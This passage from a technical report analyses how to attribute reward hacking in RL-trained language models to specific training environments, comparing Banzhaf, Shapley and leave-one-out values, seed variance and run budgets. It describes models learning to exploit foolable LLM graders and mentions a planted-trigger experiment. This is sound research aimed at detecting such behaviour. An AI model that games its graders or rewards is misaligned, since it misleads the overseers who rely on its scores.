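The formula gives w = 0.5 for t = 1, so the ordinary Banzhaf value is the best choice for players that act alone. This result assumes that the noise is independent and equally large for all subsets. If larger training sets give less noisy scores, as they can under Li and Yu's Kronecker noise, the best w is higher.

The next table shows the gain, and the loss if the behavior has redundant causes. The ratios are again in units of √m/σ and don't depend on the number of players.

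| t | Best w | Ratio if all t needed | Ratio if any one suffices | Banzhaf ratio, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.22 | 0.0006 | 0.063 |

At t = 3, the best w gives twice the ratio of the Banzhaf value when all three players are needed. But if any one of them suffices, the same w requires about 146 times as many runs as the Banzhaf value for the same precision. For large t, leave-one-out does better than even the best weighted value, starting at t = 4 with 10 players and t = 6 with 20.

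A developer rarely knows t in advance, but w doesn't have to be exact. With w = 0.75, the ratio is within 18% of the best possible for every t from 1 to 4. Choosing w is harder when the developer doesn't know whether the causes are complementary or redundant, because the best w for redundant causes is 1/(2t), on the other side of 0.5. The ordinary Banzhaf value, with w = 0.5, is a compromise that maximizes the lower of the two ratios.

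Splitting the budget can do better than this compromise. Suppose the developer uses w = 0.75 for half the runs and w = 0.25 for the other half. At t = 3, one half has a ratio of 0.17, compared with 0.125 for the Banzhaf value and 0.14 for the Shapley value with 10 players. Which half shows the effect also indicates whether the causes are complementary or redundant. For a pair, the split has a ratio of 0.23, slightly worse than the Banzhaf value.

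### Measuring combinations directly

Developers can also score pairs of players. Marichal and Mathonet study interaction indexes, which average the quantity

U(S ∪ {i, j}) − U(S ∪ i) − U(S ∪ j) + U(S)

over subsets S that contain neither i nor j. The result is positive if the two players do more together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they do less. In the earlier example with environments A, B and C, the quantity for A and B is 0.20 without C and 0.30 with it, so their Banzhaf interaction is 0.25.

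For a behavior that needs all t players, the Banzhaf interaction between any two of them is 1/2ᵗ⁻². If any one of the players is enough, it is −1/2ᵗ⁻². The sign therefore distinguishes these two cases, even though each player has the same Banzhaf value in both.

This needs no extra training. The developer sorts the MSR runs into four groups, according to whether they include only i, only j, both or neither, and combines the four averages. The estimate has a standard deviation of 4σ/√m, twice that of a single Banzhaf value, but the signal is also twice as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. However, 10 players form 45 pairs, so more of the estimates will look large by chance.

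Pairwise interactions can cancel too. In Marichal and Mathonet's example, a three-player majority game, the outcome occurs if at least two players are present. Two players need each other when the third is absent and are redundant when it is present. Their interaction is 1 − 2w, which is zero when w = 0.5 even though the outcome depends entirely on combinations.

Their framework also shows how much of the utility a list of single scores can describe. If we predict each subset's utility by adding up a score for every player in it, the Banzhaf values give the best prediction. The share of the variance between subsets that this prediction explains measures how close the utility is to a sum of separate effects. For the cheating rates of A, B and C, this share is 79%, and the interaction between A and B accounts for most of the rest. For a behavior that needs all t players, the share is t/(2ᵗ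 − 1), which is 67% for a pair, 43% for three players and 27% for four. With w = 1 − 1/(2t), it stays above 80% for all three group sizes, because most of the subsets are then close to the full set.

One score per player cannot capture the utility of every combination of players. Tian and colleagues point out that the Shapley value reduces the utilities of 2ⁿ subsets to n numbers, and they conclude that no formula can recover an arbitrary utility function from its Shapley values. If the empty subset has utility zero, the utilities can vary in 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent ways without changing any player's value. With 10 players, that is 1,013 ways.

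To address this, they split the utility into simpler parts, such as whether the model answers one particular test question correctly. They assume that each training example either never hurts or never helps on a given question, and report that violations are rare in practice. They show that, under this assumption, comparing the sum of a subset's Shapley values with a threshold usually predicts whether the model gets the answer right.

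If a subset contains k of the t relevant players, its Shapley values add up to k/t, whether the behavior requires all t players or any one of them is enough. The behavior appears once the sum reaches 1 in the first case and as soon as it is above zero in the second. The developer can't tell the cases apart from the Shapley values, so the threshold has to be found from the scores of trained models.

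### Stability and relevance are separate demands

A score can be perfectly stable between runs and still be useless, such as one that gives every player the same number or ranks the environments alphabetically. The axioms for semivalues rule out such scores, but they don't determine which subset sizes matter for a particular decision. Even among semivalues, the most consistent one may not be the most useful, as Li and Yu found with wrong labels.

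A developer therefore has to decide which mixes matter before comparing how noisy the methods are. Leave-one-out measures what would happen if one environment were removed from the production mix, though it may take many runs. A Banzhaf value is more precise, but it measures an environment's average effect in mixes of about half the environments. The two agree if the behavior is additive. The share of variance that an additive model explains, after subtracting seed noise, indicates whether that is likely.

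### Changing the measure of performance

The developer also has to choose a utility, such as how often the model cheats, how serious the cheating is, or some mixture of cheating and usefulness. A ranking can be very stable across seeds and still depend on this choice.

In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked the 100 training examples in each of eight classification datasets, once using accuracy and once using F1. They used the same trained models and random orders both times, so only the measure changed. They compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The Banzhaf ranking changed less than the other semivalue rankings on seven of the eight datasets. On Titanic passenger data, the correlation was 0.94 for the Banzhaf value and −0.19 for the Shapley value.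 On a credit dataset, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.47, respectively.

Their explanation is geometric. Many measures for a yes-or-no classifier depend on how often it correctly answers yes and how often it answers yes overall. To a first approximation, each measure is a weighted sum of these two rates. Because semivalues are linear, an example's value under any of these measures is the same weighted sum of its values under the two rates. If we plot each example with those two values as coordinates, each measure corresponds to a direction in the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. If the points lie on a line through the origin, rotating the direction leaves their order unchanged until it reverses completely. The points for Banzhaf values were nearly on a line in every dataset, while those for the other semivalues were more scattered.

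Tamine and colleagues traced this to subset size. At each size, they calculated how closely an example's marginal contributions under the two rates varied together. On the Titanic data, agreement was strongest at intermediate sizes, which get most of the Banzhaf weight. On a breast cancer dataset, agreement was high at every size, and the three semivalues they tested were about equally stable. The Banzhaf value's advantage therefore depends on the subset sizes at which the measures agree. If two measures of cheating agreed only on nearly complete mixes, leave-one-out would be the most stable.

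The exceptions support this reading. On the pol dataset, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.40 for the Banzhaf value and 0.67 for the Shapley value. Tamine and colleagues also measured how far the direction has to turn before a given number of pairs swap places in the ranking. On the breast cancer data, the Banzhaf value was the most stable for 500 swaps but the least stable for 1,000 and 1,500. Log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, cannot be calculated from the two rates, so their explanation does not cover it. The correlation between the accuracy and log loss rankings was never above 0.38 for the Banzhaf value, and it was lower than for the Shapley value on five of the eight datasets.

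Even a change of scale can reverse the ranking of environments, though both scales order the trained models the same way. Suppose environment D alone produces a cheating rate of 2% and E alone produces 10%. Adding F raises the rates to 60% with D and 50% with E. The Banzhaf and Shapley values both rank D above E, because D's lead of 10 percentage points with F outweighs E's lead of 8 points without it. If the developer uses the logarithm of the cheating rate instead, E ranks higher, because the fivefold difference between 2% and 10% outweighs the 1.2-fold difference between 50% and 60%.

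*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* treats such rescaling as one of several choices that a task leaves open. Another is how to score very small subsets. In the paper's example, a regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. The analyst could use another kind of regression for these subsets or give them the score of an untrained model, and neither choice affects the final model. One popular software package for data valuation ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

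Leave-one-out avoids both problems. It doesn't use small subsets, and an increasing rescaling can't change its ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores with one player missing. More generally, such a rescaling can't reverse two players under any semivalue if replacing one with the other never lowers the score. This condition holds for A, B and C in the earlier example, but not for D and E. The condition in Wang and Jia's theorem, that one player is better on average at each subset size, isn't enough to prevent a reversal.

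These choices also make manipulation easy. Someone who wants to favor certain players can save the trained models, score them with several defensible measures and report the one that favors those players most. For a short list of measures, this requires no additional training. A company that sells environments could do this to make its products look harmless, and the result would be as stable between seeds as an honest valuation. Fixing the measure before seeing any values removes most of this freedom, though the initial choice is still a matter of judgment.

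Preparing the data involves similar choices. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted between 1% and 30% of the entries in nine tables and filled the gaps using 12 standard methods. The rankings from four valuation methods, including the Banzhaf value, changed with the filling method. In one comparison of Shapley rankings, the Kendall correlation was only 0.32. They call the differences statistically significant, but their test shows only that the rankings are related. It doesn't show that the rankings differ by more than estimation noise. Some change is also legitimate, because filling gaps differently produces different training data.

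Errors in the test data can bias the values as well as make them noisier. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test inputs of a nearest-neighbor classifier and left the training data unchanged. The Shapley values moved toward zero, and fewer of them were positive. The noise changed which training examples were closest to each test input, so credit moved to different examples. Restoring the original spread and share of positive values largely reversed the shift, but this requires the results of the noise-free test.

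If the grader mislabels cheating and non-cheating outputs at the same rate e, the measured cheating rate is e + (1 − 2e) times the true rate. Every semivalue is then multiplied by 1 − 2e, so an error rate of 10% makes all values 20% smaller. The ranking stays the same, but the values are smaller relative to the seed noise. Averaging over more seeds doesn't undo this shrinkage. If the grader makes more mistakes on models trained in certain environments, the ranking can change too.

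### What is lost when values do not add up

Shapley values add up to the difference in utility between the full set and the empty set, which is 1 for a behavior that needs all t players. The Banzhaf values for the same behavior sum to t/2ᵗ⁻¹, which is 1 for a pair, 0.5 for four players and 0.06 for eight. Leave-one-out values sum to t for this behavior, but to zero for a behavior that any one of the players is enough to cause. A developer who sees eight Banzhaf values of 0.008 could easily conclude that the environments are harmless, although together they cause the behavior every time.

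The formulas in Marichal and Mathonet imply that the weighted Banzhaf values add up to the slope of the expected utility as w increases. For example, a behavior that needs four players appears in a random subset with probability w⁴. The slope at w = 0.5 is 0.5, which is the sum of the four Banzhaf values. Averaging the slopes from w = 0 to w = 1 gives the sum of the Shapley values, which is the total rise in utility from the empty set to the full set. The sum of the Banzhaf values measures only how fast expected utility rises when half the players are present on average, and most of the rise may come at higher w.

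A known total can also be used to check the estimates. If estimated Shapley values add up to 0.25 when the measured difference is 0.40, at least some of the estimates are wrong. This check works for estimators that sort runs by subset size, but not for permutation sampling, where the sum automatically matches the measured difference.

Payments are the clearest case for requiring values to sum to a fixed total, because a buyer has a fixed budget to divide. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* therefore uses the Shapley value to analyze payouts. But a fixed total does not make the shares objective. On a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of small subsets could raise the median contributor's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to 15 times the average.

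A fixed total also means that credit given to irrelevant data reduces the credit left for the other data. Zhang and colleagues added noise points to the training data of a nearest-neighbor classifier. The noise points all had Banzhaf values of zero, and the Banzhaf values of the original points did not change. But the noise points received nonzero Shapley values, and the total Shapley value of the original points fell by more than 25%. This is probably because even a distant point can be among the nearest neighbors in a very small subset, and the Shapley value gives such subsets much more weight than the Banzhaf value does. If the noise had never changed a prediction in any subset, its Shapley value would have been zero too.

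## How much reinforcement-learning runs differ from seed to seed

Many of the examples so far used a standard deviation of 0.10 for scores across seeds. In published reinforcement-learning experiments, it ranges from about 0.005 to well over 0.10, depending on the task, the model and the score. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the square of this standard deviation, so a developer needs a rough estimate of it before planning a valuation.

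Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing the random seed can change the result of a reinforcement-learning experiment. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting interval estimates and robust averages when only a few runs are possible. More recent studies measure where the variation comes from.

### Four sources of variation

A score can differ between two runs on the same environments for four reasons. The seed and the rollouts that the model samples can change the result of training. The score also depends on which tasks were selected for the test. The model usually samples its test answers too, so even a finished model can get a different score each time it is tested.

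Papers use "seed variance" for several kinds of variation, which makes published figures easy to misread. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine language models 20 times each without retraining them. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on two math competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. The gains that recent papers had reported for small models often fell within this range. Averaging ten evaluations removed most of the noise, and this takes little compute because it requires no training. Larger tests also reduce noise. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) repeated a test of 200 tasks five times and found a standard deviation of only 1 to 3 points.

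Prompt order and sampled rollouts alone can cause large differences between training runs. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust an image that the model receives as input. On the ToolMind task, three runs started from the same image and differed only in prompt order and sampled rollouts. Their accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, even though the test involved no random sampling. On four other tasks, the standard deviation was between 1.7 and 3.1 points.

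Starting every run from the same pretrained model removes most of the variation in starting weights but keeps the variation in rollouts. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the remaining variation by repeating only the last training stage from a shared starting point. Three runs reached accuracies of 0.672, 0.677 and 0.692. The paper notes that these figures exclude variation from earlier stages. Variation from the last stage alone is the right quantity to measure when comparing environments used in that stage.

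### Which variation more evaluation removes

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated the sources of variation in a small experiment. In a simulated world called XLand-MiniGrid, an agent has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a 7×7 grid, and it sees only the cells in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and a smaller one without it, using the same 30 seeds for both, then tested every run on the same 64 maps and repeated the test three times with newly sampled actions.

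The analysis treats the outcome of one attempt as a sum:

outcome = average + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + evaluation noise

The seed effect is how much better or worse one training run is than the others. It includes the effect of the training rollouts, since the same seed controls them. The map effect reflects maps that are hard for every run, and the seed-by-map effect reflects maps that are hard for some runs but not others. If a developer averages over R training runs, M maps and E evaluations of each run on each map, the variance of the average is

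σ²(seed)/R + σ²(seed × map)/(R·M) + σ²(noise)/(R·M·E) + σ²(map)/M

Only more training runs reduce the first term. More maps reduce all the other terms, while more evaluations reduce only the noise term. The map term cancels when both sides of a comparison use the same maps.

These are the components for the network without memory:

| Source | Variance of one attempt | Variance of a run's score on 64 maps | Share |
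|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 | 37% |
| Map | 0.0911 | same for every run | – |

In a single attempt, evaluation noise is 41 times as large as the seed variance, but averaging over 64 maps makes it smaller than the seed variance. For the network with memory, evaluation noise's share was 16%.

These components also determine how often to evaluate each run. Let A be the part of the variance that more evaluations cannot remove, and B the noise variance of a single evaluation. If a training run takes c times as much compute as an evaluation, evaluating each run √(c·B/A) times gives the most precise estimate for a fixed compute budget. With the figures in the table and c = 100, this is about eight evaluations per run. Compared with one evaluation per run, eight use 7% more compute and reduce the variance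 by a third. Achieving the same reduction with one evaluation per run would take about 50% more training runs.

The network with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and the one without it on 58.9%. The standard deviations between seeds were 8.7 and 8.2 points. With one evaluation per run, Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a true gap of 20 points takes 3 pairs of runs, a gap of 10 takes 11 pairs and a gap of 5 takes 43. Three evaluations per run would reduce the last figure to 36, and unlimited evaluations would reduce it only to about 32. The normal approximation behind these counts is too optimistic for so few runs, and a t-test would need about five pairs to detect the 20-point gap.

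Using the same seeds for both networks did not make the comparison more precise. If the runs had been independent, the gap would have had a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12 points, and the published confidence interval implies almost exactly that. A seed that produces a good result for one network is apparently no more likely to do so for the other. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar result from training on three samples of data with the same eight seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in results, and the rest came from the data sample and from differences that neither explained. Reusing seeds across different mixes of environments is therefore unlikely to cancel much noise.

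Evaluation noise matters much more when the score is turned into a yes-or-no verdict. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, which mainly required two consecutive test scores of at least 75%. About 76% of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise. Repeating the tests on the same saved models changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds. A developer who records only whether a model's cheating rate exceeds some threshold could have the same problem.

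Conclusions about new tasks need more test tasks. Estimating the gap between the two networks to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the 64 test maps, but 178 for maps in general. No number of seeds is enough to estimate the success rate of the network without memory that precisely for maps in general, because variation among the 64 maps alone gives a margin of error of 7.4 points. That estimate would need at least 140 maps.

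### How many runs an effect requires

Suppose a developer trains n models with an environment and n without it, and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ. Each average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true effect Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

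n = 2 · 2.80² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

The table shows the number of runs on each side of the comparison.

| True effect | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 16 | 63 | 566 |
| 3 points | 7 | 44 | 175 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 16 | 99 | 393 | 3,532 |

The column for 0.05 is based on *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which reports a standard deviation of about that size for language models trained on one or a few processors. Published gains of 2 points usually rest on one to three runs, and Verma concludes that most of them would not hold up under this calculation. He warns that σ must be the spread between independent runs, not between checkpoints of a single run.

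Reducing the standard deviation σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in 4-bit precision cut σ to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. But it is unclear whether the two versions are equally good. Verma claimed they were, then withdrew the claim because it rested on one seed.

### Measurements from language models

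Seeds also matter in the supervised stage, where a model learns from written examples before any reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they retrained one model with two new seeds, which changed only the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

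With only three runs, the estimate of σ is imprecise, at 4.4 points with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a 5-point effect would take 13 runs per side if σ is 4.4, but from 4 to 482 across the interval. The interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, but two scores near 76 and one at 68.7 may instead reflect an occasional failure. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

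The same three models differed little in other properties. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically between 132 and 152 words long. A developer could have measured either of these behaviors with far fewer runs than accuracy requires.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results for models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with three seeds for each of three ways of filtering the tests. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. Other measures of a model's behavior can vary more than its accuracy. In one group of the larger model's runs, the share of programs that exceeded their time or memory limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for accuracy.

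*Why2Speak* (2026) is less reassuring. It compared how much a model's actions depended on its reasoning under two reward functions, again with three seeds each. A reward for accuracy produced effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while a reward for faithful reasoning produced +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but the results for the accuracy reward alone span 0.18. With only one run per reward, either reward could have appeared better, depending on the seeds.

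Large runs can be fairly consistent in their average performance. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, repeated their training recipe three times and estimated an error margin of ±0.02 for the final success rate on math problems, which they obtained by fitting a curve to each run's progress. When they changed one part of the recipe at a time, most versions reached similar final rates, so they compared how quickly the versions learned instead. If the margin is about one standard deviation, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between two versions would take 16 runs of each, or 512,000 processor-hours in total at 16,000 per run.

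### When runs either find a behavior or miss it

The formula for n works best when scores form a bell curve. Because of exploration, reinforcement-learning scores often form two separate groups instead, one from runs where the policy found a rewarded behavior and came to rely on it, and one from runs where the policy never tried that behavior.

In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), runs on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill, either succeeded with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. An early set of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6. Ten runs of the same program included eight successes and averaged −144.9. No single run scored near either average. With a success rate of 80%, about one in ten sets of three runs would include at least two failures.

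*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports the same pattern for a harder task. With identical code, data and settings, some runs learned to solve the equations while others stalled. The best training schedule succeeded in 6 of 8 runs, and those six scored between 0.69 and 0.91. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which studied small models trained without reinforcement learning, suggests analyzing the probability that a run succeeds separately from the scores of successful runs.

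Suppose a run discovers an exploit with probability p. Its cheating rate is h if it does and l if it doesn't. Ignoring smaller differences within each group,

average = l + p(h − l)

variance = (h − l)² · p(1 − p)

The variance is largest when the probability of discovery, p, is 0.5, and the standard deviation is then half the distance between the two outcomes. If discovery raises the cheating rate from zero to 60%, the standard deviation is 0.30 at p = 0.5 and still 0.18 at p = 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.30, detecting a 5-percentage-point effect takes 566 runs per side, according to the earlier table.

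Spreads this large do occur. In the hardest case in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.35. However, there were only ten runs, and the test for two peaks missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.07). Three identical runs of a planted-trigger experiment, discussed later, reached 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, so outcomes can also fall between the extremes.

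A few runs can easily miss one of the groups. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and training will look very stable. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on each of eight simulated robot tasks, using 20 seeds. On two tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

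On average, the half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Part of this early improvement probably comes from estimating the spread more reliably, since the t-interval's multiplier for the standard error falls from 12.7 with two seeds to 2.8 with five. Tomilin and colleagues found little gain beyond five seeds on most tasks. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

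Robust averages can hide the runs that matter most for safety. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If two runs out of ten learn to cheat and the rest don't, the interquartile mean of their cheating rates is zero.

### The noise depends on the environments

The chance of discovering an exploit depends on what the model trains on. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small model on math problems with other language models as graders, some of which could be fooled into accepting worthless answers. The model exploited these graders only on hard problems. On those problems, a successful exploit received a training signal about 2.6 times as strong as on easy ones, probably because few honest attempts succeeded.

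The training mix also affects when cheating becomes common. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts cheat. It uses a few reference runs to predict how a different choice of prompts would shift the onset. In further training runs, choosing prompts based on these predictions did delay cheating. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, a short delay can mean that a run barely cheats at the end instead of cheating at a high rate.

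Results also depend on the starting model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that some models cheated during reinforcement learning if a very small share of the examples in the earlier supervised stage were bad, but not otherwise. Variance measured from one starting model may therefore not apply to another.

The noise can change with the mix. For example, suppose each flawed environment gives a run an independent 20% chance of discovering the same exploit, and discovery raises the cheating rate from zero to 60%. The last column gives the number of runs per side needed to detect the effect of adding one more flawed environment.

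| Flawed environments in the mix | Chance of discovery | Standard deviation between runs | Effect of adding one more | Runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.120 | 32 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.096 | 120 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.30 | 0.061 | 370 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.19 | 0.013 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.001 | 30,000 |

The noise rises and then falls as environments are added to the training mix. This contradicts Wang and Jia's implicit assumption that noise is equal on every subset, and Li and Yu's Kronecker model, in which each added player multiplies the variance by the same factor. An environment's effect shrinks faster than the noise, so small mixes give the clearest measurements here, as Kwon and Zou argued for single training examples. Small mixes would not have this advantage for an exploit that requires several environments together.

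Measuring the seed variance only on the full production mix can therefore be misleading. If all 20 environments are flawed in this way, the standard deviation on the full mix is 0.06. The standard deviation is three times as large on mixes of about ten environments, which get most of the weight in the Banzhaf value, so averaging the noise down to the same level takes about eight times as many runs.

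## Valuing reinforcement-learning environments with a fixed number of runs

A developer who finds that a model cheats can look for the responsible environment by removing environments one at a time and retraining. Training each model on a random half of the environments and estimating all the effects together usually takes far fewer runs. With ten environments, this method takes less than a fifth as many runs for the same precision. However, it measures each environment's effect in mixes of about half the environments, and that effect can differ from the one in the full mix.

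### From a behavior to a list of values

Before training, the developer commits to a measure, such as the share of 500 held-out tasks on which a model cheats. The choice of test tasks can substantially change a ranking. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared methods of selecting, weighting and mixing data for reinforcement learning. They ranked the same nine training configurations on 12 benchmarks balanced across math, logic and science, and again on six benchmarks that were mostly math. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.33.

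For each run, the developer includes each environment with probability 1/2, independently of the others, trains a model on the included environments with a new seed, and tests it. All runs start from the same checkpoint, so only the last stage of training has to be repeated. After m runs, a least-squares regression like the one in Kernel Banzhaf, with a constant term added, estimates all the Banzhaf values at once. Maximum sample reuse (MSR) is simpler but usually gives noisier estimates.

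If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each estimate has a standard error of about 2σ/√m. With 196 runs and σ = 0.05, the 95% interval extends 1.4 percentage points on either side. Testing ten harmless environments with such intervals produces at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Dividing the 5% error rate by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction, lowers that chance to at most 5% and widens the intervals to 2.0 points on either side.

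An environment whose corrected interval excludes zero is a candidate for further testing. To measure the effect of removing it from the production mix, the developer can train more models on the full mix with and without it. This second stage tests only one environment, so it needs only two groups of runs.

### How many runs ten environments need

The budgets below assume a 5% significance level for each environment and 80% power. One-at-a-time removal needs 11 groups of runs, one with the full mix and one with each environment removed. With groups of equal size, each needs 15.7 · σ²/Δ² runs to detect an effect of size Δ. For σ = 0.05 and an effect of 2 points, this is 98 runs per group, or about 1,080 in total.

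With random subsets, the standard error 2σ/√m has to be Δ/2.80, so

m = 4 · 2.80² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 31.4 · σ²/Δ²

This gives 196 runs in total for the same effect.

| Standard deviation between seeds | True effect | One-at-a-time removal | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 points | 1,080 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 5 points | 176 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 108,000 | 19,600 |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 17,300 | 3,140 |
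| 0.5 | 20 points | 1,080 | 196 |

Random subsets require fewer runs because every run helps value every environment. For the 2-point effect in the first row, both designs compare 98 runs that include an environment with 98 that don't. Under one-at-a-time removal, the 98 runs without environment A help value only A. With random subsets, the same 196 runs can be used for all ten comparisons, because each environment is present in about half of them. For 20 environments, one-at-a-time removal would take about 2,060 runs, while random subsets would still take about 196.

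With equal groups, removal needs 1,080 runs. Giving the full mix about three times as many runs as each of the other groups lowers the total to 850, which is still more than four times as many as random subsets need.

The Bonferroni correction raises both budgets by about 70%. For a 2-point effect with σ = 0.05, removal then takes about 1,830 runs and random subsets take 333. For a 5-point effect, the totals are 293 and 53.

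The rows with σ = 0.5 describe a two-peaked behavior, where half of the runs produce a model that always cheats and the other half produce one that never does. A standard deviation of 0.5 is the largest possible for a rate between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the number of runs needed by 100. With random subsets, 196 runs are enough to reliably detect only environments that change the chance of cheating by 20 points or more. Neither design can find small contributors to such a behavior with a reasonable number of runs.

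Even 196 runs require a lot of computation. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 automatically graded environments, which took about 1,100 processor-hours on H100s. At that rate, 196 runs would take about 216,000 processor-hours and 1,080 runs about 1.2 million. Liang and colleagues have nevertheless completed an experiment of this size, with 591 runs, including 156 in their main comparison of methods on a 7-billion-parameter model.

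### Why each run should use a new subset

These budgets count only seed noise, not the differences between the subsets' true scores. If each of the other nine environments changes the cheating rate by 5 points, MSR needs about 3.3 times as many runs as the table shows. If the effects are additive, regression needs only about 12 more runs, which brings its budgets to roughly 208 runs for the 2-point effect and 43 for the 5-point effect.

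A balanced factorial design avoids the additional runs. A standard 32-run design for up to 16 environments includes each environment in half of the runs and each pair in a quarter of them, and it contains the complement of every subset. A joint effect of two environments shifts the scores of a subset and its complement equally, so it cancels when the regression compares runs with and without a given environment. Joint effects of three environments can still distort the estimates. With ten environments and σ = 0.05, this design has about a 77% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The chance is slightly below 80% because the developer also has to estimate σ from the same 32 runs.

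It may seem safer to train several seeds on each subset and average them, but this is usually a poor use of runs. With R seeds on each of m/R random subsets, the variance of an estimated value is about

4(R · v² + σ²)/m

where v² is the variance between subsets that the regression cannot explain, mostly because of joint effects. For a fixed number of runs, increasing R leaves the contribution of seed noise unchanged and increases the contribution of v². Suppose v and σ are both 0.05 and the developer can afford 200 runs. The standard error is 1.0 point with one seed on each of 200 subsets and 2.3 points with ten seeds on each of 20 subsets.

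A few repeats are still worthwhile, because running 20 of the subsets with a second seed gives a rough estimate of σ. Regression errors much larger than σ are a sign of joint effects.

Regression also needs more runs than environments, so a developer with 400 environments and 200 runs could sort the environments into 20 families, value the families, and then split up the lowest-valued one. This works best when the members of a family have effects in the same direction, since the effects of harmful and beneficial environments in the same family can cancel out.

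### What removing an environment means

Reinforcement learning often runs for a fixed number of steps, so removing one environment gives the others more training. *Vero* (2026), which presents a training recipe for visual reasoning, dropped one of five task categories in one experiment and raised the share of each remaining category from 20% to 25%. The alternative is to give each environment a fixed number of steps and shorten the run when one is missing.

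Fixing the total number of steps instead of the number per environment can change the values even when nothing else differs. Suppose only environment A, one of ten, causes cheating. In the full mix, A gets a tenth of the steps and the cheating rate is 4%. If the total is fixed, assume the cheating rate is proportional to A's share of the steps. If each environment has its own fixed number of steps, assume A always adds 4 percentage points.

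| | A, leave-one-out | A, Banzhaf | Each harmless environment, leave-one-out | Each harmless environment, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total steps | 0.040 | 0.080 | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Fixed steps per environment | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed total, A's Banzhaf value is twice its leave-one-out value because A's share of a mix containing half the environments is about twice its share of the full mix. The harmless environments have negative values because they take steps away from A. A developer could mistake this dilution for evidence that the harmless environments teach honesty.

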